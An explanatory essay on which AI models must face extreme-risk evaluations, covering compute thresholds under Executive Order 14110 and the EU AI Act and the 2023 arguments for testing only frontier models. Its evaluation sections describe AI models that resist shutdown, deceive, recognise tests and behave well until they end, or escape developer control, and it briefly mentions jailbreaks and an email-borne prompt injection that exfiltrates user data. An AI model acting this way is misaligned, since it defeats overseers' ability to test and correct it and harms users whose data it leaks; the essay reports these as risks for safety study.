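# Which AI models must be tested for extreme risks: the case for covering only large general-purpose models, and how the thresholds are set

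## What extreme-risk evaluations are and why rules need a line

An extreme-risk evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm on a very large scale, such as many thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether it tends to behave in ways that would cause it. Most of the many models that companies, universities and hobbyists release each year do modest jobs such as transcribing speech or sorting photographs, but a few can write complex software, find security flaws in other people's software and help scientists plan experiments. A government that wants developers to check for catastrophic dangers before the public uses a model therefore has to specify which models must be tested. Most rules to date cover large general-purpose models and measure size by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

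### What the tests look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can do things such as break into computer systems, deceive people, help build a weapon, develop new AI systems or escape its developer's control. Alignment evaluations examine how a model is disposed to act, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down. The paper's rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims turn out to be bad.

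A capability test gives a model tasks and scores the results, but a low score can be misleading. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. Testers who hadn't thought of this would have underrated the model. Testers therefore need to look for abilities that a plain question does not reveal, by varying the prompts or giving the model extra training.

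Alignment is harder to test. A model may say that it does not object to being shut down, but that is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Testers can stage such a chance, but a model that recognises the test can behave well until it ends. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build for this reason, and warned that no set of evaluations would catch every extreme risk.

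They also wanted developers to test more than once. A developer would study weaker models before a large training run, test the new model at intervals during the run and again before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. After a large enough update, the developer would repeat the whole process.

### What the tests cost: Claude Mythos 5

A single case shows how much work and expertise these evaluations can require. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, at that time its most capable language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, runs to more than 300 pages. The tests for chemical and biological weapons needed many people with scarce skills. In one trial, five teams tried to work out a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Each team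 had a biologist with a doctorate, a specialist in operations and a skilled user of language models. In another trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model while three others had only the internet. In a third, six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease.

If nobody took part twice, that makes 37 people. This count excludes the outside specialists who graded the results and the panels of experts who separately probed the model, a practice known as red teaming.

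The strongest warning came from the crop exercise. Three of the six pairs had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist, and two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders thought the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, all five plans from the catastrophic-scenario trial had at least one critical gap. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for the world's leading weapons specialists, but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Groups of three or seven people are too small to settle the question statistically, so the conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgment of the work.

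Automated tests are cheaper, and Anthropic runs several, but they stop helping to distinguish between strong models once scores get too high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that most of Anthropic's case on novel weapons rested on weaknesses that people had noticed in red teaming, such as poor strategic judgement. MCNAIR listed this dependence on human-intensive work among its main observations.

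Testers also need deep access to the model. For red teaming and the trials with teams, Anthropic supplied a version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. Only the developer can provide such a version. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looks mainly at whether a model could automate AI research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and could see the model's reasoning. It also relied on information from Anthropic: scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

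More capable models take more work to evaluate. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities without first writing harder tasks.

Evaluators soon have to repeat this work for new models. Mythos 5.1 appeared 12 weeks after Mythos 5, and Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists. On September 22, METR (2026) reported on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, again after 10 business days of access. METR (2026) published its observations on the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November, noting that they were dated September 23. Anthropic ran two scenarios for Mythos 5.2 with 16 participants each, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the results a modest improvement on earlier models.

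Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers those studies unlikely to change its view of the risk. So a well-funded developer already draws a line between models that get the full set of studies and models that do not. A law has to draw one for every developer, including those that would prefer to do no testing at all.

### General-purpose models and training compute

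General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad data and can do many different tasks. Specialised models serve one field or task, such as predicting the structure of a protein. The two kinds sometimes compete. For example, one of Anthropic's biological tests measures whether Claude can outperform protein language models, which learn from protein sequences, at predicting how altered viral shells will behave.

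Both kinds consist of a large set of numbers, the parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts the parameters as the model works through data. Developers of general-purpose models start with pre-training on a huge and varied collection of text and other material, which gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is more targeted and teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools, for example. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes about 1% as many operations as pre-training. They wrote before developers began spending heavily on post-training, but even then its methods could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

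Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the car's speed.

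A short formula gives a good estimate of the total for a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation. For models that use only part of their parameters on each token, N counts only the part in use.

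Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU AI Act's line of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that US rules use. A model of the same size would reach the EU line after about 4.1 trillion tokens and the US line after about 41 trillion. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can work out in advance whether the model will cross a line.

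Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Completing Llama's total in a week would take 200,000 of these chips at that speed, and more in practice, since chips in a real training run fall short of it.

Models also perform operations whenever they answer a question, which is called inference compute. Each answer takes very little, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the compute used in training. The EU and US thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to answer its users.

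### Coverage, testing and safeguards

Debates about these rules often confuse three separate questions: which models a rule covers, what testing their developers must do, and which test results require a developer to add safeguards. A scope threshold determines which models are covered. It can be an amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, or something else, such as the developer's revenue. A capability threshold describes what a model can do in testing, and in most schemes it determines when the developer must add safeguards.

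Anthropic treated the three separately for Mythos 5.1. For coverage, the company has a written procedure for models that fall under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, and outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was part of that procedure. The testing consisted of the red teaming, exercises and automated tests already described. Anthropic then compared the results with two capability thresholds of its own. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a new type of weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, so it kept real-time conversation filters, access controls and protection against theft of the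 model. It also restricted advanced biology work, although it judged that CB-2 did not yet require this.

Applying a capability threshold takes judgement, unlike multiplying parameters by tokens. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what score would count as crossing it.

Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute is a rough guide to capability and a rougher one to risk, so they think it should not by itself determine which safeguards a model ends up with. A capability test would be hard to use as the filter, because a filter has to work early and take little effort, while a capability test needs a finished or half-finished model and, in Anthropic's case, dozens of specialists. The AI Act partly departs from this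 division by requiring cybersecurity for every model above its compute threshold, whatever the tests find.

The division matters when a model above the line turns out to be harmless. If the line is only a filter, the developer has paid for unnecessary tests and paperwork but may still release the model. A rule that tied heavy safeguards directly to the compute figure would do more damage.

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless models and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler noted that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. One rule can also be both, if it covers a large but harmless chatbot and misses a small model with a dangerous skill. A threshold low enough to cover the small model would also cover every harmless general-purpose model of the same size or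 larger.

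## 2023: the argument for testing only the most advanced general-purpose models

The main arguments for limiting extreme-risk evaluations to the most advanced general-purpose models date from 2023. Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on evaluations in May. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for such models and ways for governments to enforce them. Seven people worked on both papers. Academics and policy researchers wrote them with staff of AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as critics quickly pointed out.

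### What counts as extreme, and what counts as frontier

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely the model is used. This included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also included political harms, for which they gave no figure, such as a war between states or a widespread loss of power by governments and the public. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few tests for harm on that scale existed at the time.

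The paper leaves out risks from how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also leaves out harm from models that do important tasks badly. A hospital system that misreads scans could kill people, but ordinary accuracy tests already cover that fault.

The paper defines a frontier model as one whose abilities are close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and which differs from those models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Both conditions bear on risk, because a model that can do more tasks offers more ways to cause harm, and researchers know less about a new kind of model. A near-copy of a well-studied leading model would therefore meet only the first condition. The paper calls the definition loose and acknowledges that the average depends on which tests one counts and how much weight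 each one gets.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and escape from the developer's control. A model that escaped might earn money and buy computing power to run more AI systems. Long-horizon planning means carrying out many dependent steps and adapting when something goes wrong. Situational awareness would let a model recognise a test. The list omits broadly useful skills such as browsing the internet, although these could also contribute to harm.

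### Three problems for regulators

Many AI laws and bills focus on where people use the technology, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought this approach was valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities. They described three problems that such rules would not solve.

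"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) called one of the problems with regulating these models the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers use more compute and data, models get steadily better at predicting text, but particular skills can improve much more abruptly. Researchers had seen this with unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test every task that a general-purpose model might do. New skills also appear after release, when users find better prompts, train the model further on specialist data or connect it to tools such as search engines.

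The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users find prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out the user's private data when it reads the message. Better refusals would not solve the problem, because harm often depends on context that the developer cannot see. For example, the same writing skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

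The proliferation problem is how quickly models spread. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost much less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. They could get it if the developer published its parameters, a rival reproduced it or someone stole it. Theft can happen before release, which is one reason the authors wanted regulation to cover development as well as use.

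### The argument in six premises

Neither paper presents its reasoning as a formal argument, but together they support something like this:

1. Training on broad data gives models abilities that nobody sought (an empirical claim).
2. Causing harm on a very large scale takes many skills in combination (empirical).
3. New abilities appear first in frontier models (empirical).
4. A general-purpose model has no single use that a regulator could inspect (a point about administration).
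5. Regulators can judge specialised systems by their use (also about administration).
6. Extreme-risk evaluations are expensive and few companies can bear the cost (empirical), and rules should spare those that cannot (a judgement about fairness).

Therefore, governments should require these evaluations for the most advanced general-purpose models and leave other models to other rules.

The argument concludes that frontier models should be tested and that older or more specialised models should be exempt. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could accept the first and still question the second. The exemption depends on the claims about where new abilities appear, how regulators can judge specialised systems and who can afford the tests.

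### Abilities that nobody sought

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether skills appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the apparent jumps mostly result from how testers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises gradually from 80% to 95%. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8^10, or about 11%, to 0.95^10, or about 60%. A tester who counts only perfect answers would see a sudden jump, even though the share of correct digits rose steadily. With the right measure, a developer might be able to anticipate a dangerous skill.

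Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. For example, people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. A forecaster also has to choose a gradual measure in advance, and plausible choices may give different forecasts.

The premise does not really depend on sudden jumps in ability. If a developer trains a model to predict text and finds that it can also help plan an attack, the model has gained an ability the developer did not seek, even if that ability developed gradually. The dispute over sudden jumps matters more for the practical question of whether tests on small models can predict what a larger one will do.

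### Specialised tools and the missing skill

Very large-scale harm is hard to cause, and Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that even well-funded terrorist groups that want to cause it often fail. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and a broadly capable model is more likely to have all of them. However, they noted that users, hired workers or other AI systems could supply some of these capabilities. A team that already has money, equipment and trained chemists may lack only one capability, which a specialised model might provide.

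Anderljung and colleagues cited a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as deadly. Yet the paper's definition of frontier AI excludes specialised models, even dangerous ones, because existing laws should already cover them. Someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends or at least foresees the harm, so courts can more easily hold that person liable. Where existing laws do not clearly apply, Anderljung and colleagues called changing them "appropriate and urgent".

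That reasoning fits a model built to do harm better than the one in the example, which was a tool for finding medicines. A regulator who examined its intended use would have seen pharmaceutical research. Finding the danger required asking what else the model could do, which amounts to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Defenders of the exemption can answer that the team would still have to make, store and deliver a substance from its list of toxic molecules to use it as a weapon. A general-purpose model that could help with those steps and also operate the specialised tool would be more dangerous than the tool alone, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to study models with external tools attached. The need for many skills is therefore a good reason to test general-purpose models first, but it does less to justify never testing specialised ones. Specialised biological models have since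 posed the greatest challenge to the exemption.

The boundary between general-purpose and specialized models is also unclear. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at the breadth of the training data. A huge collection of web text would count as broad, while weather records would not. If a developer could adapt a general-purpose model into a dangerous specialized one, the original would still count as a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues were not fully satisfied with any of their ways of drawing this boundary.

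### Early warning from the frontier

Leading developers train at the largest scale and use the most efficient methods, so a skill that needs both should appear in their models first. This is the main reason for exempting weaker general-purpose models from testing.

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model leaves the category once rivals overtake it, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. A newcomer might later train an equally capable model for much less money, and a rule that applied only to the current frontier would not cover it. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* called the term helpful for discussing the most advanced models of the moment but warned against confining AI governance to them.

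The usual reply is that testing the frontier gives early warning. If testers find a dangerous ability in a leading model while few other developers can match it, governments and companies can prepare before the ability spreads. For example, they might fix vulnerable software or require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Regulators can also extend testing to smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues expected that, once regulators had found models with dangerous capabilities, they could identify other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, including runs well short of the frontier. Reassuring results are also useful, because if the strongest models cannot do something, weaker general-purpose models probably can't either.

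The warning is more useful the longer other developers take to catch up. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. DeepMind had a language model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. A group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. About three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers built an imitation of it for less than $600, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.

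A leak can spread a model much faster. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. The paper warned that its examples were not necessarily typical, and later evidence on how fast abilities reach smaller models has made it more important to know whether they are. Early warning also fails if testers miss the ability, as they would have missed GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning.

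One option in Anderljung and colleagues' appendix deals more directly with the relative meaning of "frontier". A regulator would set the threshold at the most capable model that tests had shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and would exempt developers of any model likely to perform worse. The threshold would rise each time a stronger model passed. If a model failed, the threshold would stay below it, and later models with the same abilities would still be covered even if they had become common.

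This solution is hard to apply because someone must predict which of two models will be more capable. A model trained with less compute may be the more capable one if it has better data or a more efficient algorithm. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty and breadth of ability, because a regulator could apply that definition without first judging how dangerous a planned model might be.

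### Regulating the model or its use

Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai accepted that a general-purpose model has no single use, but concluded that regulators should control high-risk uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, rather than regulate the models themselves. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began with a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' proposal. He argued that nobody can guarantee that an AI model will never serve a harmful purpose, and that the same is true of a computer or a pen. The law usually punishes the person who does harm with a tool and not the toolmaker. Howard also argued that training a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to something.

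Howard was right that tests cannot guarantee safety, but they can still be useful. A developer that learns its model could help an amateur make a weapon can restrict who uses it or decide not to release it. Liability applies after the harm, and Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with harms too serious for later remedies to be enough. Criminals and hostile governments are also harder to regulate than hospitals or power companies. Testing is compatible with Howard's idea of protecting laboratories, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted society to strengthen such defences.

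The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. Supporters of regulating models say that it puts the work on developers and leaves everyone else freer to use the technology. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considered it broadly feasible to regulate AI applications within a country, but thought that the structure of global AI development weakened the usual methods of regulating frontier AI. Because general-purpose models have no single use, inspecting uses will miss some dangers, but this doesn't show that a government can successfully regulate the models.

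### Who can afford the tests

Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions for small and academic developers, whose models they thought would add very little to the overall risk. They observed that a company able to pay for a very large training run could probably also afford to comply with regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. Belfield thought that governance could focus on five to ten of the largest companies in the world, and that the few capable of frontier training runs would do them only once or twice a year. Anthropic used dozens of specialists to test Claude Mythos 5, which a university laboratory could not do.

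Howard doubted that frontier training would stay limited to so few developers. GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train, and even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies had annual revenue of $7 billion. Volunteers might also train a large model together over the internet, on the graphics chips in their gaming computers. Belfield expected rising costs to keep the number of developers small, since a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But Belfield acknowledged that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, training across scattered computers advanced, or greater scale stopped producing better models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people could build frontier models, regulators might need to put more effort into controlling how the models are used and defending against them.

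More fundamentally, a model is not safe just because its developer cannot afford to test it. Cheaper tests or public funding would be as fair to small developers as an exemption, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. Cost justifies leaving a model untested only if there is another reason to think the model is probably harmless, such as its distance from the frontier.

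### Whether the rules favour large companies

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" (discussed in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Some critics thought such rules would favor companies like OpenAI. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that restricting advanced AI to licensed companies would benefit only the incumbents. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, Jack Stilgoe, a participant who works on responsible AI, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda and added, in a post quoted in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI".

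Howard gave the most detailed version of the objection. People inside an AI company can use the full model, while everyone else gets a restricted service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this unequal access gives the company more political and economic power than everyone else. The company can also use its best model to build the next one, which extends its lead. A licensing board would decide who could compete, so the leading companies would have a strong reason to influence it. Licensing would be especially hard on open-weight developers, because they cannot control how other people modify a published model. Howard thought society would be safer if many independent experts could study the strongest models and build defences with them.

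Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the dangers of their proposal included regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control its regulator, and the concentration of power. They suggested countering these dangers with independent expertise, a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen, and government support for wide access to low-risk AI. They thought licensing was appropriate only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

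Limiting the rules to frontier models partly answers the objection that they favour incumbents, because start-ups with modest models are exempt and the richest companies have the most to comply with. It does not help a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier. How much incumbents gain depends on what the rules require. A duty to test models and report the results adds a cost, which Belfield expected to be minor, whereas a licensing requirement lets an official keep a competitor out. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, found several reasons to think that approval like that used for new medicines would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it in a simple way.

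The objection is therefore stronger against licensing than against testing, but the two can overlap. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a mature system might require an auditor or regulator to approve risky training runs.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present harms

Other critics thought that extreme risks were getting too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday while AI was causing problems in the present. In *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, published by the University of Washington, Nancy Jecker argued that fear of distant disasters suits technology leaders because it can displace discussion of what their products do now. Jecker pointed out that most people in the industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will cost them a loan or parole.

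Rules that apply only to frontier models and extreme harms would do nothing about a biased lending system, but both papers presented their proposals as additions to other work. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to extend a set of tests that already covered bias and toxic language, and Anderljung and colleagues called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems. This is a good answer if governments have time to address both kinds of risk.

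Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe change what the public worries about in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about existential risks on most measures.

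In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment found no such fall. The study is fairly good evidence that alarming headlines do not make readers forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about whether legislators and funders neglect those problems, because it measured opinions just after people had read the headlines.

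### Turning the argument into a definition

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning "dangerous capabilities" into a legal test involves value judgements and may sometimes be technically impossible. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist discussed the definition in workshops with academics, industry and civil society in the summer of 2023. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors to the workshops.

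The simplest option that Anderljung and colleagues considered was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They gave the example of 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and a regulator does not have to argue about what the number means.

The paper also described ways a compute threshold could fail. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time. The paper suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. A developer could also publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it crossed. The paper therefore considered minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the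 threshold compute. It offered 10^26 only as an illustration and did not recommend a definition.

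## October 2023 to September 2024: the first numerical thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used Anderljung and colleagues' illustrative figure of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. In December, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold ten times lower for the AI Act. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that combined 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost. Drafters of all three tried at some stage to describe advanced or dangerous capability in words, but companies could easily apply only the number.

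### Executive Order 14110: reports above 10^26 operations

The order concerned what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

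That definition is close to the concerns of the 2023 papers, but a developer cannot apply it without first testing the model for dangerous abilities. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for deciding which models companies had to report, and it supplied interim conditions until then. For general-purpose models the interim condition was a single number, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training. (A separate and much lower line applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.)

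*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the numerical threshold alone determined which general-purpose models were subject to the reporting duties.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it, say who held the model's parameters and how they guarded them against theft, and share the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

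So the order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to report. Heim and Koessler still thought the duty would strongly push companies to test, because they would not want to look irresponsible to the government.

The order also required companies to report any networked cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A cluster a tenth of the size would take about four months, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described 10^26 as a number of operations per second,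 which would be a million times the speed of a cluster at the reporting threshold.

When Biden signed the order, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training GPT-4, one of the largest models at the time, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of that threshold. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold by July 2024.

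President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released the following month. If so, no released model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. Companies may still have had to file reports, because the order also covered training that was planned or in progress. In September 2024, ABC News wrote that some companies had probably already started building models of that size.

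### Where 10^26 came from

The White House published no technical derivation of the 10^26 threshold. It could not have based one on tests of models that large, because none existed. A series of public proposals from the preceding months shows roughly how the number ended up in the order.

One of the earliest proposals came from Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In April 2023, he suggested in *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, models with more than 100 billion parameters, and training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among proposals for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the order's threshold, but a bit operation is a smaller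 unit than a FLOP. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, Matheny's figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat below the order's threshold.

In May, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best available option. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large models, with a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities.

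On September 19, Jeff Alstott, who was also at RAND and had previously worked on technology and national security at the White House, suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations to a Senate subcommittee. He described this as "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). His remark is the closest thing to a published reason for the number, but it only compares the threshold with existing models and does not estimate how much compute would make a model dangerous.

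Alstott also wanted much stronger duties for models above the threshold than Biden's order imposed six weeks later. Developers would have had to protect their models against theft and submit to an independent assessment, with checks before, during and after training. Models that failed could have been held back until the problems were fixed. Biden's order used the same threshold for a reporting requirement.

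RAND was involved in drafting the order, although accounts differ on how much. In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, demanded that Matheny explain RAND's role. Cruz cited a *Politico* report that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section containing the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly hostile, and in it Cruz accuses the Biden administration of wanting to use AI rules to censor Americans. He also overstated how closely the order followed Alstott's recommendations by claiming that it captured all six. The order's reporting duties did not include an independent review that could hold a model back.

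Alstott's proposal is a likely source, given the timing, the identical figure and RAND's part in the drafting, but no public document confirms it. The figure was also widely discussed at the time. In the same month, a report from the Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed barring developers from building general-purpose models above 10^26. People who disagreed about what should happen above the threshold could agree on 10^26 because it was the next power of ten above the largest known models.

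### The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with each other and does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other danger. Heim and Koessler read it as a moving standard, arguing that lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models at a particular time.

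Under the next paragraph of Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. The US order covered a general-purpose model if and only if it crossed its compute threshold, whereas a model below the EU threshold can still qualify, and the provider of a model above it can argue that it should not. The presumption is still in force in the version of the law dated July 27, 2026, which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

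### Models below the line, and ways out for models above it

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* gives the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. The others include results on benchmarks, how many businesses and individuals use the model, what kinds of input and output it handles, how autonomously it can act and what tools it can use. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

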